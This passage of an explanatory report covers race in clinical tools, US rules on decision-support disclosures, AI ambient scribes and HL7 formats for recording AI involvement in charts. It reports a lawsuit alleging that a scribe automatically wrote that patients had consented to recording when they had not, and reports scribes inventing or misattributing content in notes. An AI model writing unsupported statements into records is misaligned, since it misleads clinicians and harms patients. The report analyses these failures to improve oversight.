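Leaving out the patients in the last three rows, almost half (104 of 213) got no correction because a document was missing. Patients who received no time back were more likely to have recent blood tests from regular dialysis as their only evaluated source. Those tests were taken after dialysis began, so they can't establish when kidney function had reached the threshold. These figures come from a single centre, and others may have better archives. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, reports that 32% of Black patients' listings nationally received a correction in the first year, but that figure doesn't separate, among the rest, patients whose records were missing from those whom the equation had never delayed.

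How thoroughly a centre searches for evidence also matters. Boston Medical Center reports that the national study's team wants more research into why centres have used the corrections so unevenly. In June 2025, the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed that each centre write down which sources it will search, such as its own charts and laboratory, outside laboratories and the dialysis centres that refer patients. Staff would then note in each patient's chart whether they had found the evidence. This note resembles a decision record's entry for inputs sought and not found, and it would let an auditor tell whether a report was lost or nobody had searched for it.

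The committee considered giving every centre the same list of sources but rejected the idea as too prescriptive because record systems vary. That flexibility has a drawback for patients, since a centre could follow its own protocol perfectly and still miss a report held by a laboratory the protocol omitted.

Race also remains an input to the correction. Poff explains that recorded race is the first criterion, so a centre would not assess a patient registered as white. If a laboratory had treated a patient as Black in 2016 but her transplant centre registered her under another race, she could lose the correction through a clerical error. The committee therefore proposed that centres have a written procedure for confirming each patient's race. Commenters had asked for stricter checks, such as having patients validate the entry, but the committee declined to require them. It agreed, however,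 that centres should take care not to exclude people of mixed ethnicity.

### The duty to look for race among a tool's inputs

The transplant network could order these corrections because it runs the waiting list. For other clinical tools, a federal anti-discrimination rule from May 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, puts the responsibility on hospitals, clinics and insurers that use the tools and receive federal health funding.

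The rule defines a "patient care decision support tool" as any tool, "automated or non-automated", that supports clinical decisions. A kidney equation on a laminated card therefore counts, as does an AI system that reads scans. The rule has three parts:

- A covered organization must not discriminate through its use of such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
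- It must make reasonable efforts, on an ongoing basis, to identify tools that use inputs measuring any of these characteristics.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The second and third duties have applied since May 2025. Unlike California's list for insurers' software, the rule doesn't specify which inputs are permitted. A hospital may keep a tool that uses race if it has dealt with the risk of discrimination. The rule still covers the 2021 version of the kidney equation, which dropped race, because it uses age and sex.

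The term "reasonable efforts" is vague. A hospital can look up the inputs of a published equation in a minute, but it may have to ask the vendor which inputs a commercial sepsis model uses. A second federal rule was supposed to make that information available.

### Vendors' disclosures, and the decision to drop them

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies EHR software. Its HTI-1 rule (ONC, 2024) added disclosure requirements for decision tools. Certification is voluntary, but almost every hospital uses certified software.

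The rule covers evidence-based and predictive tools. Evidence-based tools apply published clinical knowledge, for example to warn a doctor about an allergy. Predictive tools use models that "derive relationships from training data", according to the definition quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Taken literally, this definition also includes the kidney equation, because statisticians fitted its weights to patients' data. But the laboratory usually calculates the eGFR and sends the number to the EHR, so the EHR vendor may have no tool of its own to describe.

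Vendors had until the end of 2024 to provide what the rule calls source attributes. These are facts about a tool that users can look up in plain language, and for predictive tools people often call the set a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the main ones:

| What the user could look up | Examples |
|---|---|
| Origin | Developer, funding source, release and revision dates |
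| Sensitive inputs | Specific demographic data, social circumstances, health assessments |
| Purpose of a predictive tool | Its output, intended use and uses to avoid |
| Development of a predictive tool | Descriptions of the training and test data |

A hospital trying to comply with the anti-discrimination rule could find the answer to its main question in the second row, but that row falls well short of an input specification. The minimum list of inputs focuses on personal characteristics, so a vendor could satisfy it without disclosing that a sepsis model used antibiotic orders. The attributes also describe the tool in general, so they cannot show which data it used for a particular patient.

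In December 2025 the government proposed removing both the source attributes and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5, argues that the disclosures had not helped anyone. EHR vendors had reported that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. The government knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or changed a disclosure since they became available at the start of 2025. It had estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis software could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it no longer believed these benefits were appearing.

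The lack of public evidence is a weak argument after less than a year. Vendors could count how often users open a disclosure, and users may be opening them even though no counts have been published. The committee that decides whether to buy or switch on a tool is a more likely reader than a nurse on a night shift. It has more use for a description of the tool's inputs and tests, and may need to read it only once.

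The government's argument about uneven treatment was stronger. Certified EHR vendors had to make the disclosures, but many other companies selling similar AI to hospitals did not. ASTP/ONC acknowledges that it lacks the legal authority to put them all under one policy. The proposal also cites President Trump's 2025 order to remove barriers to AI development, and vendors' complaints that the requirements were costly and slowed innovation.

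The health department received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The American Hospital Association supported much of the deregulation but asked the government to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label. The comparison suggests that the disclosures could be worthwhile even with few readers, since a label can help the few buyers who check it and can discourage a manufacturer from using an ingredient it would have to declare.

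ONC published its final rule on 28 October 2026, effective from 28 December. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) explains that the rule cut only 14 of the 34 certification criteria that ONC had proposed to remove, but still eliminated all the source attribute disclosures and the risk-management duty. Hospitals and clinicians had objected that this would leave them to vet AI tools on their own, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC has indicated that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

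Vendors can still publish the information voluntarily, and hospitals can demand it in their contracts. The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their software agreements for this reason. A large hospital system may well get a full list of inputs that way, while a rural clinic with little bargaining power may get nothing. The change to the certification rule doesn't repeal the anti-discrimination rule, so both providers would still have to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use race.

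### What changes when race is removed

The case for removing race from the equation was strong for transplant candidates. A patient's recorded race is a crude stand-in for muscle mass or anything else that affects creatinine, and the equation applied the same factor to all Black patients. The resulting error put some patients' estimates over a fixed threshold, so they lost years of credited waiting time.

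Removing race did make the equation less accurate for some groups, however. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared estimates with directly measured filtration. Their median errors, in the usual eGFR units, were:

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the race factor | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
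| 2009, with the factor deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted again without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Refitting the equation halved the error that deleting the factor would have caused for Black participants. But the new equation's error for them was about as large as the original's, in the opposite direction, and it was less accurate for everyone else. The gap between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. Most participants had much healthier kidneys than transplant candidates do, so these figures cannot be applied directly to someone near the threshold of 20.

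Whether an error in the estimate does harm depends on the decision. An estimate that is too low gets a patient onto the transplant list sooner, but it could also lead a doctor to give too small a dose of a cancer drug or withhold a diabetes drug that the patient could safely take. An estimate that is too high for a white patient may delay the diagnosis of kidney disease. Defenders of the new equation can reasonably accept a modest loss of accuracy to treat patients with the same blood result alike. But when a dose has little margin for error, a clinician should get a more accurate measurement.

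A better input can reduce the conflict. Cystatin C, a blood protein, also rises as the kidneys fail, but it depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that an equation using both substances, without race, was more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between the groups. It requires an extra test, which costs more and isn't available everywhere.

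Anyone can verify that the kidney equation no longer uses race, because its three inputs and their weights are published. Those inputs also give the laboratory little to infer race from. An AI model that reads an image has far more information. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, and the models achieved an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays. Body-mass index predicted race hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.55. The models still worked on heavily degraded images, and the researchers could not identify a feature they could remove to hide a patient's race.

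Gichoya and colleagues trained their models to detect race, so this doesn't prove that a model trained to find pneumonia uses race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. Disease models that carried more information about patients' demographics tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. Special training methods could reduce those differences, but the improvement often failed to carry over to images from other hospitals.

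A specification could therefore accurately list race as a forbidden input for such a model, but a hospital would learn little from it about how the model treats Black patients. The federal duty to identify tools has the same weakness because it covers inputs that "measure" race. An X-ray model without a race field could go unidentified, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply to its use.

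To find such differences, a hospital has to compare the model's errors across racial groups, which requires knowing each patient's race. The hospital can keep race out of the model's inputs and store it where only auditors can use it, much as a sepsis record can include the time of the first antibiotic order without the model receiving it. Deleting race from the records would prevent this comparison, and would have prevented the transplant centres from finding the people whom the old equation had delayed.

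## AI-written visit notes and the recordings behind them

Software now drafts many of the notes that insurers' tools and other clinical systems later read. An ambient scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient, transcribes it, and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign. Abridge, one of the main vendors, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. The note stays in the chart for years, but the recording may be deleted within weeks, so anyone who later questions the note may have no recording to check it against.

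### From the conversation to the signed note

Suppose the woman who takes lisinopril saw her doctor a few weeks before her potassium rose. She told him that she had switched to a low-sodium salt, which often contains potassium chloride, and that her husband was dizzy from his tablets. The scribe's draft read, "Follows a low-salt diet. Reports dizziness on current medication." The doctor remembered that it was her husband who was dizzy, so he deleted the second sentence. He kept the first because it sounded right, and signed the note.

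Her chart now contains a reassuring statement about her diet instead of a warning about her potassium. To find out how this happened, an investigator would have to work backwards from the signed note through the doctor's edits, the draft and the transcript to the audio. Which of these records still exist depends on the clinic and the vendor.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, a data-protection guide for England's public health service, lets clinics delete the audio and transcript once a professional has signed off the note. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports a patient's claim that a San Diego clinic told him his recording could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. Some mental health providers at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system,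 say Kaiser has not explained how long it keeps recordings, where it keeps them or who can open them, although providers have to get patients' consent. They spoke to American Community Media, whose article appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Your mental health provider might be secretly tracking sessions with AI* (2026).

| Material | How long it lasts | What nobody can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
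| Audio | Until sign-off under the NHS guide; about a month at the San Diego clinic, according to the lawsuit | Whether the software misheard a word or confused two speakers |
| Transcript | Until sign-off under the NHS guide; elsewhere it depends on the contract | Whether the draft added, dropped or changed something |
| Draft and edits | Depends on the product | What the clinician corrected |
| Signed note | As long as the rest of the chart | Not applicable |

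In the invented case, both the audio and an accurate transcript would reveal the salt substitute. The draft and the edits would show only that the doctor deleted one sentence and kept the other. If only the signed note remains, the doctor appears to have recorded a low-salt diet himself.

The error can do harm twice, because the doctor relies on the note to remember this visit and other software uses it as input. A renewal system that opens her chart would find a signed statement about her diet and nothing to prompt a question about potassium. The charts that Utah's AI office wanted Doctronic to retrieve could contain errors like this one. A note on the man recovering from a stroke might record that he walks ten metres but omit "with one person's help", which would make an insurer's denial seem justified.

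An AI scribe may also use the note as input at a later visit. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which advises hospitals and clinics on adopting scribes, lists information from health records among their possible inputs. A mistake in one note could then reappear in a later one, where a reader might take the repetition as confirmation that it is correct.

### A consent that the patient says he never gave

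In July 2025, Jose Saucedo went to an appointment at a clinic run by Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system that had started using the AI scribe Abridge in April. He later learned from his medical notes that the scribe had recorded him. His lawsuit alleges that nobody told him about the recording or asked for his consent, and that Abridge automatically inserted statements into charts saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". The lawsuit estimates that more than 100,000 patients may have been recorded during the rollout.

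Saucedo filed the proposed class action in San Diego County Superior Court in late November 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that he wants damages, a correction to his records and proper consent in future. Sharp has said that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it cannot comment on pending litigation, according to a news report on ArcaMax. ICT&health's *Rechtszaak VS over mogelijke privacy schending AI-verslaglegging* notes that Abridge's website advises clinicians to ask for consent and offers sample wording. The allegations remain unproven, and no court ruling on them appears to have been published.

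If the lawsuit's claim about the automatic statements is correct, the software recorded that patients had consented without any input showing that they had. A scribe's only inputs are the audio from its microphone and what staff or other systems enter. A clinician would normally ask for consent before starting the recording, so the audio would not include the question or the answer. The same standard sentence would then appear whether the patient had agreed or had never been asked. The clinician who signs the note could delete the sentence, but stock phrases are easy to overlook.

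A better design would treat consent as an input with its own source. Before the recording starts, the clinician would select "agreed", "refused" or "not asked", and the software would store that answer with the time and the clinician's name. The software would record only if the answer was "agreed". The clinician could also repeat the question once the microphone is on, so that the patient's reply is in the audio. Someone could still enter a false answer, but the hospital would know whom to ask.

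The recording of Saucedo's visit might not have settled the dispute, because it could capture only what the doctor said after starting it. If the clinic deleted recordings after a month, as it reportedly said, the audio was also probably gone by the time Saucedo sued, unless someone had stopped the deletion.

### Sign-off, deletion and audit in the NHS

In England, clinicians don't need a patient's explicit consent to use an AI scribe for that patient's own care. They must tell the patient at the start of the session that they are using one, and if the patient objects, they have to write the note themselves.

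NHS England makes the clinician responsible for the note's accuracy. The clinician has to check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any mistakes before it enters the record. This requirement stays the same as the software is used more, whereas physician review in Utah's pilot drops to a sample. If the scribe has also translated the conversation, someone who understands the other language may need to check the translation. The guide recommends ending a letter or summary with a line saying that a scribe helped write it, a plain-text counterpart to the machine-readable tags that mark AI-written data.

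After sign-off, the clinic can keep only the note, unless it needs the audio or transcript for longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. That exception matters because NHS England also calls for ongoing audits of the notes, with monitoring data collected independently of the manufacturer. An auditor with only the signed notes can find contradictions and empty sections, but cannot discover that "low-salt diet" was wrong. A clinic that keeps some recordings for this purpose also has to change what it tells patients, because the guide's sample wording includes a promise to delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes.

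Patients in England have a right to copies of the audio and transcript for as long as the clinic holds them. Once a patient asks for copies, the clinic must pause any deletion and respond within a month. If the clinic deletes both at sign-off, a patient who reads the note a week later can no longer get copies.

A recording can also contain errors, for instance if the doctor mentions a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. Under the guide, the clinic should flag the statement as inaccurate so that nobody bases a decision on it or repeats it in another document. The clinic isn't expected to alter the recording.

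### How often drafts are wrong, and how often anyone notices

The error rates in published tests look low until one multiplies them by the length of a note. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, cite a test by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of the output was hallucinated, meaning that the software had made it up. Nearly half of the invented content was clinically major. If that rate applies to each sentence, and errors occur independently, the chance that a note of 30 sentences contains at least one invention is

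1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30 ≈ 36%.

Major inventions alone occur in about 0.7% of sentences, which gives each draft about a 19% chance of containing at least one. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would therefore get roughly four such drafts a day. In practice the errors probably cluster in long or confusing visits, so fewer notes would be affected, but some would contain several errors.

Human review removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a fall of about 88% in clinically significant errors, from 63.6% to 7.8%, after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. If doctors caught a scribe's major inventions at the same rate, the doctor with 20 patients would still sign a note containing one about every other day.

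The true figure could be worse, because a language model's inventions are fluent and usually fit the rest of the note. Older speech recognition mostly mistranscribed words, and those errors often look odd on the page. *For the record* explains that omissions are even harder to catch, because the clinician has to notice that something is absent. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, or an hour and a half for 20 visits.

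Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures*, studied obstacles to that editing. They collected 2,267 passages about scribes, written between 2023 and 2025, from 162 threads in four Reddit communities for clinicians. Contributors described invented content, omissions and statements attributed to the wrong speaker, along with crashes, delays and awkward copying between programs. They linked these problems to rigid templates, poor connections with the EHR, billing pressure and lack of time. Whether an error stayed in the note seemed to depend heavily on whether the clinician had time to review it.

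The passages can't show how common any of this is. Of the 93 search terms, 80 combined a vendor's name with a word such as "error", "hallucination" or "privacy", so the sample was bound to contain many complaints. Atiku and colleagues also could not verify that the contributors were clinicians or that any patient was harmed.

Time pressure could make clinicians' review of AI-drafted notes worse. In the American Community Media article in the Los Angeles Times, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a therapist and union steward, said that managers at Kaiser frequently recommend Abridge to colleagues under investigation for late notes. If so, the pressure to use AI drafts falls most heavily on some of the clinicians who have the least time to check them.

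AI-drafted replies to patients' messages provide further evidence on how clinicians treat AI-written text. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used before sending. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 529 cases (58%) and from a blank reply in the rest. Only 227 of the messages sent (about a quarter) kept more than a tenth of the draft's text.

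The clinicians in that study also changed the medical advice. One draft told a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The clinician advised four weeks instead and explained what would happen if the result was high.

These clinicians were clearly not approving drafts automatically. But the amount of editing doesn't measure how many errors reached patients, since a clinician can rewrite most of a message and keep the one wrong dose. To measure that directly, researchers need to use drafts with known errors and count how many get through. Automation bias is also probably stronger for notes than for messages, because a clinician who rejects a draft note has to write up the whole visit from memory, while a three-sentence reply takes only a minute to write from scratch.

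Some states now regulate the review. PYMNTS reports that Rhode Island requires a review of the note, and that California requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read. Skimming a message presumably counts as reading it, so a careless check could remove the need for the disclaimer without making the message safer.

### Hyperscribe's fixed list of chart commands

Shah and colleagues describe Hyperscribe, a system made by the EHR company Canvas Medical that limits how a scribe can change a chart. The software produces commands instead of one free-text note. Each command is a defined update, such as adding a diagnosis or creating a medication order, and the software can produce only the types of command on its list. It processes the conversation in short segments during the visit and can revise earlier commands based on later segments.

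Each segment passes through four stages, and the software receives more information about the patient at the later ones:

| Stage | Output | What the stage works from |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Timed text with a label for each speaker | Audio |
| Detection of instructions | Clinical intentions, each matched to a type of command | Transcript with speakers |
| Filling in details | Fields with standard codes for diagnoses and drugs | Instruction and basic demographics |
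| Building commands | Updates ready for the chart | Details, full chart, questionnaires and vital signs |

The developers withhold the patient's history from the third stage so that the software doesn't present an old fact from the chart as something said during the visit. Most of the specifications discussed so far apply to a system as a whole, but this one permits an input at one stage and forbids it at another.

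When a clinic switches on audit logging, Hyperscribe stores the language model's prompt and response at every stage. For the woman with the salt substitute, the log could show whether "low-salt diet" was in the transcript or was added at a later stage. If it was in the transcript, only the audio could show whether she had said it. The logs also create a privacy problem because the prompts contain the patient's words. A clinic that promises to delete the transcript therefore has to deal with the logs as well.

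Limiting the types of command does not ensure that their content is true. One clinician reported that Hyperscribe had recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. A command adding the father's illness to the patient's problem list would still be valid in form. Clinicians who reviewed Hyperscribe's output for the study also found that it had included the doctor's personal anecdotes in the patient's history.

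The developers concluded that the system confused speakers because the instructions at the second stage were vague. They rewrote the instructions to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and they switched to a speech-recognition service that was better at telling voices apart. Only two complaints of this kind followed. Because they made both changes, it is hard to know which one helped.

To compare versions of the software, the developers had 20 clinicians write scoring guides for 823 cases, of which 736 came from real visits by 168 patients. For each case, two clinicians independently read the transcript and the patient's history, picked the best and worst of several notes, and listed weighted criteria for a good one. A language model then scored new notes against these criteria. The developers accepted a guide only if, over three scoring runs, the best note's lowest score was higher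 than the worst note's highest.

Shah and colleagues tested seven versions, with ten notes per case for each. The first four had median scores of 83% to 84%, and the last three 94% to 95%. The increase came when the developers switched to newer language models. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on prompts and data structure had barely changed the median.

Many notes can also be poor even when the median score is 95%. In the last three versions, a quarter of the notes scored about 81% or lower. The typical guide had five criteria, so if they carried equal weight, a score of 80% would be equivalent to failing one of them completely. The test for accepting a guide is also fairly easy, because the language model has to tell a clinician's best note from the worst but doesn't have to detect a single wrong fact in an otherwise good note.

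The developers collected 107 comments from clinicians during live use of the software between September and December 2025. The most common complaint, in 39% of comments, was that the software failed to produce a proper command, often because the treatment plan was too brief. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December. Those percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December, and they don't give an error rate without the number of visits. They also include only errors that clinicians noticed, which excludes any false statement a clinician signed without noticing it.

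The developers also monitor technical reliability. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to write a note hit an error, usually because the language model's output had the wrong format. Automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%, but this rate does not measure whether the notes were correct. Canvas Medical funded the work and employs or contracts with four of its nine named contributors, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

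### Links from each sentence to the transcript

A scribe could make review easier by linking each sentence of the draft to the part of the transcript that supports it. The doctor in the invented case would select "follows a low-salt diet" and see the patient's words about a low-sodium salt. He could then check the sentence in a few seconds without relying on his memory. A fabricated sentence might have no supporting passage, and the software could highlight it.

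Links would help less with omissions, because a fact missing from the note has no sentence there to select. To catch them, the software would have to highlight passages of the transcript that contributed nothing to the note. Much of a visit is small talk, so a clinician might soon learn to ignore the highlighting.

The links can also be wrong. If the same language model writes the sentence and chooses the passage, it may pick one that sounds similar but doesn't support the claim. And if the transcript contains a mistake, the link will make the false statement look well supported. In a noisy room, for example, "I never had chest pain" could be transcribed as "I've had chest pain", and a reviewer would have to listen to the audio to find the error.

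Clinicians also might not use the links. Someone with four minutes to review a draft might check two sentences and trust the rest, or trust every sentence because it has a link. Published evidence that links help reviewers catch more errors is hard to find. A trial could test this by giving two groups of clinicians the same drafts with planted errors, providing links to only one group, and counting the errors left in the signed notes. Until someone runs such a trial, it is reasonable to provide links but not to shorten the review because of them.

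### Keeping or deleting the audio

There are good reasons to delete the audio early. A recording contains much that a clinician would leave out of a note, such as remarks about a relative's drinking or a violent partner. NHS England tells clinicians to remove unneeded information about other people when they review the draft, but that information remains in the audio. Patients may also say less if they know the recording will be kept, which would make the note worse.

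Long storage also gives vendors more opportunity to use recordings for their own purposes. For patients, who holds the audio may matter as much as how long it is kept. In November 2026 a mother sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio over its scribe, alleging that the vendor kept recordings or transcripts of pediatric visits and used data from them to improve its commercial models (National Law Review, *The Doctor Is In … and So Is the AI*). A proposed class action against Allegheny Health Network alleges that patients knew about an AI tool but not that Abridge could keep their conversations for commercial purposes (National Law Review, *AI in the Exam Room*). TechTarget describes an April 2026 lawsuit against Sutter Health and MemorialCare over alleged recording without consent. Courts have yet to test these claims.

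Hospitals could face large damages for recording visits. California's penal code allows $5,000 per violation, according to the Sharp lawsuit as reported by ArcaMax. One violation for each of the 100,000 patients in the lawsuit's estimate would total $500 million, although a court might award far less or nothing. Deleting the audio would not remove this risk, because the alleged violation is the recording itself.

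Storage costs are a weaker argument. Fifteen minutes of compressed speech takes up about 4 megabytes, so 100,000 visits would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Securing the recordings, answering patients' requests for copies, and paying people to listen to them cost more.

On 7 August 2026, a Washington trial court ruled that one such recording was exempt from the state's law on access to health records because it served an "administrative purpose". The patient, Gail Renee Raphael, wanted the audio of a video visit in which her doctor described failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist and then withdrew as her doctor. Henry's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports the ruling for the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting this treatment of recordings. The ruling is a trial court's decision on one state's statute, so it doesn't bind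 courts elsewhere.

The medical associations compared the audio to dictation or handwritten notes, which doctors have long discarded after completing the chart. They argued that the audio contains no professional judgement and that only the final note is part of the care. The comparison describes the workflow reasonably well, but dictation is the doctor's own account, whereas the audio records what both the doctor and the patient said. Software also wrote the first version of the note from the audio, which is useful for checking that version because it contains no professional judgement.

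Clinicians may also benefit from keeping the audio. If a patient claims that nobody warned her about a side effect, a recording of the warning is far better evidence than a sentence in the note that the AI scribe may have added. The audio could also show that she was not warned.

A clinic could get much of the benefit by keeping a small share of its recordings. If 2% of signed notes contain a serious error, an auditor would need to compare around 750 randomly chosen notes with their audio to estimate that rate to within about one percentage point. That is less than 1% of the recordings from 100,000 visits. The clinic would have to avoid telling clinicians which visits it chose, since they might check those notes more carefully. It would also have to tell patients that it keeps some recordings for this purpose.

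An audit sample would rarely help with an individual dispute, so the clinic could keep all other recordings for about 30 days after patients get access to their notes, giving them time to read the notes and object while the evidence still exists. Even 30 days might be too short for the woman on lisinopril, because she would have had no reason to question "low-salt diet" until she reached hospital. If the clinic had stored the linked transcript passage with each sentence of the signed note, a reviewer could still see that she had said "low-sodium salt". These excerpts would take up almost no space and expose much less of the conversation than the audio, but they would not show what the note had left out.

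## Data formats for recording what an AI system read and did

A clinic may keep the transcript passage that supports each sentence of a visit note. A reviewer at a hospital elsewhere can use these passages only if they are sent with the note in a format that the software at both sites can process. The common format for exchanging health data is Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR, pronounced "fire"). HL7, which maintains FHIR, is drafting a guide to recording an AI system's part in a chart entry.

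FHIR divides a chart into small units called resources. A potassium result is a resource of the type Observation, a prescription is a MedicationRequest, and a plan for follow-up is a CarePlan. Each resource has an address, such as Observation/881, that other resources can use to refer to it. Types for record-keeping include Provenance, which describes how people or software produced or changed another resource, and AuditEvent, which is one entry in an access log.

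### From a label to a full account

*AI Transparency on FHIR*, which HL7 put to a ballot in January 2026, offers four levels of detail. The least detailed is a label: software adds the code AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted", near the top of a resource, where other programs can find it in any type of resource. A more specific version marks a single element, such as the diagnosis in a laboratory report. If the scribe's note about the woman's "low-salt diet" had carried the label, a renewal system could have detected that AI helped write it. But the code doesn't show whether the note is accurate or whether a doctor checked it.

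The next level covers the model's name and version, its training data, and whether it always gives the same output for the same input. Much of this can go into a model card. HL7 shows how to attach cards in two formats, one from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one from CHAI. The same card applies to every decision, so it doesn't record what the model read about a particular patient. The card's contents also depend on what the vendor is willing to disclose, now that the US government has dropped the rule that made EHR vendors describe their predictive tools.

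The data-source level of the record lists the model's inputs. HL7 separates the request, which includes the prompt and the patient's data, from reference material such as guidelines and drug-interaction databases. This level is meant for people who need to know which data the AI did and did not receive.

The fullest level also records the process, including the people and systems that contributed to the result, their roles, and any clinician who checked the output. It also covers measures against bias, such as restricting the AI to a controlled medical vocabulary.

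In a later working draft, HL7 merges the four levels into two. The label becomes mandatory for every resource that AI has influenced, even if AI changed only one element. All other details go into Provenance, which is optional unless a law, a policy or another guide requires it, so readers can't tell from a missing Provenance record whether AI was involved. Between the two versions, HL7 considered leaving the label optional because it might have adverse effects in some uses. HL7 also lists the removal of experimental codes among its changes, so readers still can't tell from the label whether a draft has been checked. HL7 now numbers the working draft 1.0.0, for trial use, but marks it as not an authorized publication.

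Making the label mandatory was sensible, since readers can't interpret the absence of an optional one. The weakness is HL7's definition of AI, which includes any computer-based logic that might affect confidence in the data. On a broad reading, that covers the kidney equation. If nearly every resource carries the label, clinicians will ignore it and will need the Provenance record to find out anything useful.

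### A Provenance record for one care plan

Suppose the woman with the high potassium recovers in hospital, and her doctor asks an AI system to draft a care plan for the weeks after discharge. The system receives a summary of her stay, her latest potassium result of 4.6, and the hospital's protocol for follow-up after high potassium. At 14:05 it drafts a plan with no lisinopril, no salt substitutes, and a repeat potassium test in seven days. The doctor approves the draft at 14:20.

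HL7's *Provenance AI full lorem ipsum* is a sample record for an AI-drafted care plan, named after the dummy text that its prompt requests. With the same fields, and version numbers added, the woman's record could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Target | CarePlan/19, version 1 | The output that the record describes |
| Occurred | 14:05 | When the AI system drafted the plan |
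| Recorded | 14:20 | When the software wrote this record |
| Policy | Hospital's rule allowing AI-drafted plans | The authority for using AI here |
| Reason | Treatment; AIAST | Why the activity took place, and that AI took part |
| Agent, author | Device/planner, release 3.2 | The AI system, with a link to its model card |
| Agent, verifier | Practitioner/52 | The doctor who checked the plan |
| Entity, source | DocumentReference/77, version 2 | Summary of the hospital stay |
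| Entity, source | Observation/881, version 1 | Potassium of 4.6 |
| Entity, derivation | PlanDefinition/8, version 4 | Follow-up protocol |
| Entity, prompt | Full text, with the doctor as its author | What the doctor asked for |

These eleven lines can help a reviewer find out why a plan left something out. If the plan omits a warning about salt substitutes, the reviewer can check whether the protocol contained one. Other gaps may come from the prompt. If the doctor asked for "a short plan, medicines only", the software was not at fault for leaving out diet.

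The record contains less about the doctor's review. HL7's example has one time for the activity and one for the recording, but no separate time for the verifier. A hospital could write a second Provenance record for the approval, which would show that 15 minutes passed between draft and signature. The hospital would still need to decide where to record what the screen displayed and any input the system looked for but did not find.

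Edits also need their own record. If the doctor shortens the wait for the repeat test from seven days to five, the chart should keep both versions of the plan and name the doctor as the author of the change. Otherwise a later reader would attribute the five days to the AI system.

HL7's guide also labels the prompt inconsistently. Its written rules give the prompt the role "derivation", but its example uses "quotation", so a program that searches by role could miss it. The HL7 example from January had filed the prompt as a type of model card. Such problems are normal in a draft, but two vendors could both follow the guide and still produce records that each other's software misreads.

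A more basic limit is that the system producing the data also reports AI's part in it. HL7 treats detecting AI as outside the guide's scope. If the planning software fails to list the potassium result, or a vendor decides not to label its output, nothing in the record shows that the information is missing.

### Whether to keep the fullest record after the first months

In the ballot version, HL7 cautions that the fullest level is "very verbose" and "may not be justified beyond initial model use". The later draft omits this caution but makes Provenance optional, so hospitals still have to decide how much to record.

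Storage is a minor cost. When Wu and colleagues tested ClinGuard under load, each transaction used about 16,000 tokens, the word fragments a language model processes. At roughly four characters per token, that is 65 kilobytes of text. A hospital that kept all the text from 10,000 such transactions a day would fill about 240 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap hard drive.

The length causes more trouble for other systems and for people. Hospitals have to exchange the extra resources along with the chart entry, and investigators have to find the few relevant lines among hundreds.

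Dropping the detail after initial use is still risky, because a few hundred error-free cases can't rule out rare errors. If physicians also review fewer cases over time, as Utah plans, investigators would depend more on the detailed record just when a hospital following HL7's caution might stop keeping it.

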